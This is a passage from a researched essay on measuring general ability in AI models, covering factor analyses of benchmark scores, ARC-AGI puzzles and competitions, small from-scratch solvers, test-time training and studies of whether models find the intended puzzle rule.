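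The research group Epoch AI combines 41 tests into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, the typical correlation between two tests of different kinds is 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for tests of the same kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the index's method, acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model, because one may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

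The number of factors also depends on the analysis. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks. With ordinary percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. After Kearns converted the scores to log odds, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, two factors accounted for roughly 40% each. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between Burnell's three factors and Ilić's one partly to tests that cover too few kinds of ability.

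Most of these tests are also unsuitable for testing whether quick learning is a separate ability. Ilić and Gignac found no separate factor for fluid reasoning, but two of their three fluid tests were made up of mathematics questions. In the third, models had to identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Scores on this test correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two, but at 0.95 with a reading test. Ilić and Gignac call for better measures.

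Burnell and colleagues used a pattern-matching task, which is closer to a novel puzzle. Across 29 models, scores on a version with abstract symbols had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 0.40 for a version in ordinary language. Neither figure is precise with so few models, but the first gives little support to the idea that puzzle-solving and knowledge are unrelated.

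### Why the scores rise together

Two abilities that depend on completely different mechanisms can still correlate across models if both improve with the amount of training. If training accounts for 70% of the variance in each, their scores will correlate at 0.7, about as strongly as the tests in these studies. This is a realistic concern, because Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of similar models, the main component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

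Removing the effect of scale weakens the correlations but does not eliminate them. When Kearns adjusted for the number of weights in each model, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend over time from 19 models' scores on five tests, and the main component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining correlations could still come from other shared causes, since size and release date are weak indicators of the quality of the training data or the methods a developer used.

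Krakauer also argues that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived, from 92% of the variance to 64%, but the second figure comes from only four models. Krakauer's other evidence for growing specialization is that, once the main component is removed, the remaining correlations between the five tests are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because when five tests contribute about equally to a component, what is left after removing it must add up to nearly zero.

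Models are also far less independent of each other than people are. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on one another. For their strictest sample, they treated models of the same size with similar names as duplicates. The results hardly changed under looser rules that kept more models. But models with very different names may still share starting weights, and nearly all models learned from overlapping collections of internet text. A sample of 591 models therefore contains much less information than a sample of 591 unrelated people.

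Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

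Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. The first component explained about half the variance. A weaker second component, on which Claude models scored highest, combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not extend to everything else. However, the second component was only borderline significant.

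### Intelligence and achievement

School marks in history and chemistry tend to correlate, and good teaching in both subjects can be part of the reason. Psychologists therefore distinguish intelligence from achievement. Gignac and Szodorai (*Defining intelligence*, 2024) define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve new goals, and achievement as what someone has attained in a field through instruction or practice. An exam that students have prepared for measures achievement, even if the questions are hard.

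Practice can raise a score greatly without improving the general ability behind it. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, but in another study, training people to remember digits did not even improve their memory for letters. Practice also raises scores on Raven's matrices, a well-regarded test of fluid reasoning in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. People who took a 36-question version three times got about two more questions right each time, apparently because they knew the format and had better strategies.

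Gignac and Szodorai conclude that the general factor in AI scores may be better described as "artificial general achievement", because developers often train models on material similar to the tests. On this interpretation, a model that scores high on the factor has learned a lot about many subjects but would not necessarily learn a new one quickly.

Gignac and Szodorai also object to Chollet's definition because learning is only one of many human abilities. In the standard psychological model, learning efficiency is a fairly narrow ability, mainly how easily a person stores new information such as the names that go with faces. Chollet's skill acquisition includes working out an unfamiliar rule, which psychologists would count as fluid reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about words. More importantly for the two views, they point out that prior knowledge helps people learn new tasks.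 Achievement can therefore contribute to later learning, and the accumulated-skill view would predict a strong correlation between the two.

### A separate axis for puzzles

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, separates puzzles from knowledge by replacing Epoch AI's single scale with four. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual puzzle test called VPCT define the scale that the lab calls fluid intelligence. Difficult science questions define a second, and the remaining two cover work as an agent and older question-answering tests.

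The analysis behind this apparent support for the compact-capacity view treats groups of people as test-takers alongside the models. Most people score nearly perfectly on the puzzles and little better than chance on the science questions, while many models do the opposite. Differences between people and machines may therefore account for much of the separation, and they don't show that the two abilities vary independently among models.

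The data also cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. The lab obtained a consistent set by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones.

### One model's scores on three tests

ARC Prize's results for July to November 2026 include 19 models with scores on all three ARC-AGI tests. The models' rankings on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 correlate at 0.92, and their rankings on ARC-AGI-2 and the ARC-AGI-3 games correlate at 0.89. These correlations may not reflect a single ability, because the models' ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 53% to 96%, and a wide range tends to produce a high correlation. Among the seven models that scored between 78% and 93% on ARC-AGI-2, the correlation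 with the games is only 0.46. For example, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8%.

Perhaps the games require a separate ability. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to new interactive environments. Some pairs of models rank in opposite orders on ARC-AGI-2 and the games. GPT-5.6 beat xAI's Grok 4.7 by 31 points on ARC-AGI-2 but did slightly worse on the games, where Grok scored 10.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 6.5 points lower than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 42 points higher on the games. A single ability could not produce these reversals by itself. But Sonnet 5.5 came out two months after Opus 5, and Anthropic may have trained it more on games.

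A model could also have all but one of the abilities the games require. Suppose winning a level requires noticing what each action does, remembering it, working out the goal and planning a route. If a model succeeds at each of these 90% of the time, independently, it wins 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of levels. If its memory works only 10% of the time, it wins about 7%, even though its other three abilities are unchanged.

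Standard factor analysis is poorly suited to tests that require several skills at once because it adds abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried a version of its model in which a test requires all of its skills, but the calculation did not converge.

The third possibility is that the test set-up was unsuitable, which was part of GPT-5.6's problem. OpenAI tripled that model's score by preserving its reasoning, but tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, far below Gemini 4 Argon's 97.5%. The set-up may also have held back DeepSeek's model, or that model may have had more preparation for grid puzzles than for games.

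For GPT-5.6, a missing component seems more likely than a general inability to learn, because changing its memory alone made such a difference. The two views would still differ on what else was missing. On the accumulated-skill view, it could be a learned skill, such as exploring an unfamiliar game, which practice on other games would supply. On the compact-capacity view, the learning mechanism might already be there but need a better memory to work properly. Correlations across models cannot show which explanation is right, because models differ in too many ways at once.

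## Small systems, synthetic puzzles and training at test time

A better comparison would use systems whose training is fully known. Some developers have trained small networks from random weights only on ARC puzzles, so they can list everything the networks learned from. Comparing these networks with pretrained language models on the same puzzles is the most direct way to see what broad prior knowledge adds. Many systems of both kinds use test-time training and augmentation.

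### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights using the examples from the puzzle the model is about to answer. Neural networks did badly on ARC-AGI-1 before developers adopted this method. None scored above 1% in the 2020 competition, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues helped popularize the method in 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, test-time training reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in that year's competition. Chollet and colleagues report that all the top teams adapted their models at test time in some way.

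Suppose a puzzle has three demonstrations. A program can make three practice problems with known answers by hiding each demonstration's output in turn and training the model to produce it from the other two. Three problems are too few to train on, so the program also makes altered copies of them. After a short period of training, the model answers the real test grid. The program then restores the original weights before starting the next puzzle.

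Changing all the weights of a large model for every puzzle would be slow. The solver in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with:

W + B × A

If B has 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,000 columns, training changes 128,000 numbers, less than 1% of the total.

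### Turning one puzzle into hundreds

Augmentation makes the altered copies. If a puzzle's rule is that red blocks fall to the bottom, turning every grid 90 degrees clockwise makes a puzzle in which red blocks move to the left. Swapping red and blue makes one in which blue blocks fall. The new puzzles are just as solvable as the original, provided the program changes every grid in the same way. A grid has eight orientations, counting mirror images, and there are 362,880 ways to rearrange nine colours while leaving black alone, so one puzzle has up to 2.9 million versions.

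Solvers also use augmentation when they answer. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, by a programmer who publishes as mvakde, describes the usual procedure. The solver answers many altered versions of the test grid separately, up to 800 in mvakde's case. It then reverses the alteration in each answer, for example by turning a rotated grid back, and groups the identical results. The two most common grids become its two permitted guesses. This works because correct answers match, while mistakes tend to differ. The solver in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* instead adds up how likely each candidate answer is under the model across the altered versions.

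### Networks that start from random weights

The most extreme example is CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, which has only 76,000 weights. Chollet and colleagues explain that it trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, produces an answer and starts again from random weights for the next puzzle. Although it never learns from other puzzles, it scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

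CompressARC is based on the minimum description length principle, which prefers whatever explanation makes the total description of the data shortest:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections needed to reproduce the grids

Memorizing every grid makes the first part long, and a simple rule that gets many cells wrong makes the second part long. The shortest possible total is close to the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula, and nobody can compute either. CompressARC instead minimizes an estimate of the length that training can reduce by small changes to the weights, so it doesn't have to search through a huge number of possible programs.

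The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in June 2025 by the Singapore company Sapient, attracted far more attention. It has 27 million weights and scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Its developers attributed the score to a design inspired by the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms that the model performs well for its size but finds that its two-module design contributed little to this. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The testers ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its effect. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about five percentage points, and some of that drop may be because HRM uses more computation.

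A loop that feeds the network's answer back in for revision mattered much more. One round of revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. Networks trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher even when limited to a single pass.

HRM also answers without the demonstrations. It receives only the test grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, so it must already have stored the puzzle's rule in its weights. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle that was not in its training, and it has no in-context learning. ARC Prize likens the method to writing a program by adjusting weights, though unlike an ordinary program, this one is hidden in the network. The testers suspect that it will not generalize.

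The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplifies HRM to a single network. The network keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM, with only 7 million weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The count of seven million weights leaves out a large table of numbers that stores information about each version of each puzzle. TRM trains more than 300 million weights if the table is included, according to an estimate by mvakde. Seven million is a fair measure of the size of the network that processes a grid, but it greatly understates how much the system can memorize.

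Later, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde nearly matched TRM with an ordinary transformer and no revision loop. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Training and answering took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. An earlier version with half as many layers and 28 million weights had scored 27.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

This result weakens the case for revision loops, which Chollet and colleagues had called the central theme of progress in 2025. The ablations show that HRM's performance depends on its loop, but a network with a different design can perform as well without one.

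These scores are respectable compared with those of people, who averaged 60% on the same public puzzles when LeGris and colleagues allowed them two attempts. People do about as well on the second test as on the first, but the three networks with the highest scores on ARC-AGI-1 scored between 2% and 8% on it. Networks trained from scratch seem able to learn many single rules but few combinations of rules. A related 7-million-weight network by Xinwang Chen and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble, and its remaining failures included counting, comparison and combining several steps.

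### How much the other puzzles help

HRM trained on demonstrations from 960 puzzles: 400 from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and 400 from the evaluation set that testers would use to score it. The training data excluded the hidden answers, so this wasn't cheating. But a person taking the test cannot study all 400 evaluation puzzles before answering the first.

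When ARC Prize trained HRM on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, its score fell from 41% to 31%. The testers concluded that practice on other puzzles contributes little and that most of the performance comes from memorizing solutions to the puzzles in the test. But the network still learned each puzzle alongside the 399 others. A cleaner experiment would train a new network on each puzzle separately. The testers had no time to do this, but guessed that the result would be close to CompressARC's score of about 21%.

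Their guess looks right, because when mvakde trained the 44% transformer on each puzzle alone, its score fell to 20%. But that result goes against their conclusion, since it suggests that more than half of the transformer's score depends on learning from other puzzles. Part of the drop could have come from using settings that suit training on many puzzles but not on one. However, CompressARC was designed for single puzzles and also scored 20%.

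These results partly support both views of quick learning. A network with no experience of any other puzzle solves one in five, so those puzzles don't require a large stock of earlier skills. Nor was having read an enormous amount of text enough for GPT-3, which solved none. But practice on a few hundred related puzzles doubles the score, much as the accumulated-skill view predicts. That practice was highly relevant, since according to mvakde every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles.

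### A solver without a neural network

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, uses no neural network. Its core knowledge is built in by hand, as Chollet recommended. It searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's demonstrations by repeatedly altering the most promising candidates and keeping the best. It scores programs by a combination of errors and length, as in CompressARC.

AlexNot uses hand-written pattern-matchers, based on core knowledge, to guide its search. For instance, if every output is a piece of its input, a matcher might suggest cropping. The final program is readable, so a person can see what rule AlexNot has found.

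AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle. None of the small networks above scored as high on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger also compare AlexNot's score with the top three private scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. This comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, because anyone can study the public puzzles while writing pattern-matchers.

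The hidden puzzles provide a better check. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, which won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private puzzles. The combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC cannot.

AlexNot has hardly any experience of its own, since it works out each puzzle from a few demonstrations. But its designers built in much of the knowledge it would otherwise have had to learn, as Deep Blue's engineers did. Deep Blue's built-in knowledge was about chess, whereas AlexNot's is meant to be what every puzzle-solver already has.

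### Pretrained models and synthetic puzzles

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA built NVARC. They started with a pretrained language model of 4 billion weights, more than 50,000 times as many as CompressARC has. They trained it further on synthetic puzzles and used test-time training on each puzzle in the competition. According to ARC Prize's summary of the 2025 results, the system also included components based on TRM, so even the winning pretrained entry relied partly on a tiny network.

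A synthetic puzzle is one that a program makes. A developer or a language model writes a program for a rule such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and the program can produce any number of demonstrations by applying the rule to random grids.

Some systems produce their own practice material. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, has a pretrained language model write and revise programs for puzzles, then trains the model on the record of its attempts. It scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without training on human-made solutions or using a special programming language for grids. The model therefore got better at finding programs through practice, though it had already learned to program during pretraining.

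Synthetic puzzles are also a reason to distrust high scores. According to mvakde, language models are learning to solve ARC puzzles, not to reason in general. If their extra training had produced a general ability, the models that did well on the first test should also have done well on the second when it appeared, but their scores dropped. This argument is somewhat convincing, because people's scores show no such drop. It is less convincing as an explanation of the later rise in models' scores, which better general reasoning could also have caused.

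mvakde suggests that the organizers ban synthetic data from the two grid tests and rank systems by how much they learn from a fixed amount of data. These rules would bring the tests closer to Chollet's definition, but they would exclude nearly every language model.

### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles and announced that 2026 would be the test's last year as an official contest. Faisal reports that four teams passed the target. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%, up from NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Tufa Labs came second and won the contest for the ARC-AGI-3 games with 72.56%.

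These programs had to run offline on limited hardware, but entrants could download pretrained models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 350 gigabytes. Frieder removed some of its parts and stored most of the rest at three bits per weight, then trained the reduced model to behave like the original.

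For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model separately write programs and test them on the demonstrations. A further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, the model proposes a rule, tests it with a few moves, and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Everything the system learns about a game is in its input or its files. Its weights never change in response to the games, so it doesn't use test-time training on them.

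The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Both figures come from the public leaderboards, so they are not directly comparable with the winners' private scores. Some of the entries also used weights that had received extra training by trial and error. Frieder concludes that the result came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. But all of those choices build on a large pretrained model, so the conclusion doesn't mean that broad pretraining was only one factor among many.

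Other entrants found that hand-made aids could even hurt performance. ARC Prize's account of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, awarded for the best entries up to the end of June, describes an earlier Tufa Labs system that used a pretrained model with 27 billion weights and played by writing and running code. The team reported that its gains came from better models and from letting the model see images of the game, and that hand-crafted tools made the system worse. The third-placed entry could generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off.

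The competition also produced the best result so far for a network trained from scratch. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, which used the semi-private puzzles in 2025. The score is more than four times TRM's and higher than NVARC's, though the network is about a fiftieth of NVARC's size. How to interpret the score depends heavily on the training data, because a network trained "from scratch" can still be trained on millions of synthetic puzzles.

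| System | Weights | Learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle being solved | 20% (public) | 4% |
| HRM | 27 million | 960 puzzles | 41% (public), 32% (semi-private) | 2% (semi-private) |
| TRM | 7 million, or over 300 million with its table | ARC puzzles, including test puzzles' demonstrations | 45% (public) | 8% |
| mvakde's second transformer | Not stated; eight layers | ARC-AGI and ConceptARC puzzles | 44% (public) | 7% |
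| AlexNot | None | Hand-written knowledge | – | 13.3% (public) |
| 76-million-weight model | 76 million | Not stated | – | 35.7% (leaderboard) |
| NVARC | 4 billion | Pretraining and synthetic puzzles | – | 24.0% (private) |
| Frieder's system | 176 billion before reduction | Pretraining and trial and error | – | 87.2% (leaderboard) |

Pretrained systems have a large lead on ARC-AGI-2, but the table cannot show how much of that lead comes from broad knowledge, because the larger systems also use far more computation and their base models may have trained on similar puzzles. A fairer experiment would pretrain a network on text without any grid puzzles and compare it with an untrained copy.

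### What "from scratch" leaves out

A network with random weights still has priors, because people chose its design. Language models normally read text as a single line, so two cells that touch vertically in a grid can be far apart in the sequence. To avoid this, mvakde gave each cell three coordinates, for its row, its column and whether it belonged to the input or the output. The network could then treat the output as a sheet lying directly on top of the input. Replacing the three coordinates with a single number lowered the score from 44% to 24%.

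The network received the same string of numbers with every example from a given puzzle, indicating that one rule applied to all of them. Without this string, its score also fell to 24%.

Pretrained models benefit from similar help. In 2025 the ARChitects took second place with a pretrained model of 8 billion weights, after replacing its one-dimensional position encoding with a two-dimensional one. Data alone may not make up for a poor design. A standard image transformer failed on most ARC puzzles even after training on a million examples of each.

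CompressARC has no training set, so its design has to supply any knowledge it can't get from the one puzzle it is solving. Its network is equivariant, which means that certain changes to the input, such as a rotation, change the output in the corresponding way. It therefore doesn't have to learn that a rule still holds when the puzzle is rotated. HRM and TRM get much the same information from augmentation, which is training on altered versions of each puzzle. ARC Prize found that 30 altered versions per puzzle brought HRM within 4% of its best performance, although HRM's developers had used 1,000.

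These priors are small, but Chollet's formula counts priors by how much of the solution they supply, and a few well-chosen assumptions can supply much of it. A language model's knowledge of French history takes up far more space but doesn't help with a grid puzzle. CompressARC's small size and lack of pretraining therefore don't show that it learns more efficiently than a language model.

mvakde takes the strictest position, treating augmentation, synthetic data and built-in assumptions all as a kind of cheating, including the augmentation in the 44% transformer. On this view, the field's reliance on them shows that it still lacks some breakthrough in learning. But every learner needs assumptions, and even newborn chicks have some about objects. It seems more useful to ask whether an assumption helps with many kinds of task or only with ARC. Assuming that objects persist is useful almost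 everywhere, whereas the assumption that colours are interchangeable suits ARC but would be wrong for tasks such as reading traffic lights.

The small networks are weakest on breadth. HRM cannot attempt a new grid puzzle, let alone a game, without more training, whereas Frieder used one pretrained model for the puzzles and the games. To support the compact-capacity view, a small system would have to learn quickly in several unrelated fields. Case and Danger have taken a step in that direction with a second version of AlexNot, which rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data.

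## Altered puzzles as a check on whether models find the intended rule

A small network, a program search and a large language model get the same credit for a correct ARC grid, whatever rule they used. Some researchers therefore alter the puzzles, or ask extra questions about them, to find out which rule a system used.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. As Kearns explains, an ability such as reasoning is a *construct*, which nobody can measure directly in the way one can measure height. Testers need indirect evidence that a score means what they think it means. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several kinds of evidence, which would apply to ARC-AGI roughly as follows:

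| Kind of validity | What a tester would hope to find |
|---|---|
| Face | The puzzles look like tests of working out new rules |
| Content | The puzzles cover every important aspect of learning new skills |
| Convergent | Scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of quick learning |
| Discriminant | Scores are less closely related to tests of other things, such as factual knowledge |
| Predictive | Systems with high scores go on to learn other new tasks quickly |
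| Ecological | The puzzles resemble real situations that call for quick learning |

When Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019, he wrote that their validity was not established and recommended large studies of people to investigate it. Many other benchmarks also lack evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

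Bean and colleagues advise testers to examine why systems fail. For example, developers use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to measure reasoning, but a model can also fail because it misreads a question or makes an arithmetic error. To avoid penalizing arithmetic errors, Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7, which the scoring program then calculates.

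A puzzle score can overstate or understate how well a system has found the intended rule. It overstates this when the system gets the right answer by a shortcut. In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. Models usually receive such grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated a rule that sorted the rarest digits and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted every demonstration and happened to give the right answer, but it has nothing to do with which cell is in the middle.

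A system may also find the rule and still get the answer wrong. In a puzzle about copying an object into a rectangle, one person put the copy in the right place but deleted the original.

### Ten puzzles for each concept

Both of these puzzles come from ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. The collection has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids for each puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver must keep only the lines with the same orientation, and a third requires comparing two halves of a grid. A shortcut might solve one of these puzzles but is unlikely to solve them all.

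People got an average of 91% of the test grids right, with up to three attempts at each. The program that won the 2020 ARC competition averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. When people failed, they had often grasped the concept but made a mistake in applying it, whereas the program's mistakes seldom suggested that it had grasped the concept. The human average may be a little high, because the researchers excluded 67 of the 482 participants for failing very easy puzzles or giving meaningless explanations. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because it had to read the grids as digits, while people saw them in colour.

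### Asking models to state their rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the same 480 test grids to three reasoning models, both as digits and as images. The models had one attempt at each grid and had to state their rule and draw the output. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong. They compared the results with the answers and rules of the people in the ConceptARC study, who had worked from images.

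These are percentages of all test grids when the models could run code. The rule figures for digits and for people are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 58% | 7% | 14% |
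| People | – | – | 73% | At least 54% |

When the grids were presented as digits, o3 produced far more correct grids than Claude, yet the two models stated the intended rule about equally often. About half of o3's lead came from answers with unintended or wrong rules, and the rest from applying the intended rule more accurately. Of o3's correct grids, 27% came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure for people was 9%, excluding rules too unclear to judge.

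With images, the models more often stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. When they stated the intended rule, o3 drew the wrong grid about half the time and Gemini about four times in five. Grading only the grids would have overestimated how often o3 found the intended rule with digits and underestimated how often all three models found it with images.

The comparison with people is incomplete. The ConceptARC researchers asked people for their rules only after correct answers, so nobody knows how often people who answered incorrectly had found the intended rule. People also couldn't sort colours by their code digits, because they never saw the digits. They might have found some of the same shortcuts if they had been given the same text as the models, but nobody has tested this.

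The models' stated rules seem to be a fair guide to how they produced their answers, since rule and grid matched in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. But when the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule received the same label all three times in only about 55% of cases. The averages were stable, so the results are better evidence of a model's general habits than of how it solves any particular puzzle.

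Some puzzles also seem to test whether a model can write out a large grid. Given the grids as digits, o3 scored 80% on puzzles about counting, which often have tiny outputs, while people scored 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, where the solver has to reproduce the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

### Changing the symbols

Beger and colleagues also tried the symbol test on which the two views of quick learning disagree. They replaced the ten digits with characters such as "!", "&" and "@" and left everything else the same. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs on the public evaluation puzzles fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

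The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual digits, which is plausible given the other evidence that models train on ARC material. The accumulated-skill view predicts such a drop. But GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its score on the first test and about two-thirds on the second, so most of its success did not depend on familiar symbols. Some of the drop may also come from trouble reading the new symbols. The researchers, who call the experiment preliminary, did not check for this by asking the model to copy grids in both notations.

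### Seeing a grid and reasoning about it

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning. They had a model describe each picture in words, then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. The model saw only one picture at a time when writing the descriptions, so the descriptions could not reveal the rule.

On Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles on five-by-five grids, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. A second test, ACRE, requires working out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 22% by itself, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 93% by itself, so most of the gap between the two models on this test came from a difference in visual perception.

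The results for Mini-ARC are less clear. Wang and colleagues attributed 39 of 44 failures in a sample to perception, but they counted only the earliest mistake in each. If a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, they recorded only the misreading. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles. Perception and reasoning are also hard to separate here, because deciding which cells form an object is often a large part of solving an ARC puzzle.

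Presenting grids better can still make a large difference. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) placed the grids on a canvas that a standard image network could process like a photograph. They trained the network from scratch on ARC data alone and used test-time training. The network scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the human average, although it had no language to state a rule in.

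### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than complete one more example. *PotARCin* therefore tests five other uses of each puzzle's rule. After seeing the usual demonstrations, a model has to:

- write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid
- judge whether each of five input-output pairs follows the rule
- make up a new pair that follows it
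- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to an input that could have produced it

The researchers tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new puzzles of their own. A model passed a puzzle only if it succeeded at all five uses.

| Model | Public puzzles: correct grid | Public: all five uses | New puzzles: correct grid | New: all five uses |
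|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Much of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that succeeds 85% of the time at each of five unrelated tasks will pass all five only 44% of the time. To test whether varied questions reveal more failures than repeated ones, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it attempted each use once more, and in 20.2% when it attempted a single use five times. Varying the questions therefore exposed some additional failures, but GPT-5.4 failed nearly as often when the question type stayed the same.

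The models' failures on puzzles for which they had written a correct program are more telling. By the paper's counts, they still failed to make up a valid new pair 16% of the time on the public puzzles and 40% of the time on the new ones. When working backwards, they failed 10% and 30% of the time. The researchers compare this to a Potemkin village, with correct answers as the façade. But each task took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again each time. It may have failed to find the rule again, which is different from knowing the rule and being unable to use it.

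The models might also have done better with more reasoning, since the researchers mostly used low-effort settings. When they turned off Claude's extended reasoning, the share of public puzzles on which it passed all five uses fell from 38% to 22%.

MiniMax drew more correct grids than Kimi on the public puzzles, but Kimi passed all five uses almost twice as often. This reversal in the rankings is harder to explain away, and it shows that the ordinary score doesn't fully measure how well a model can use a rule.

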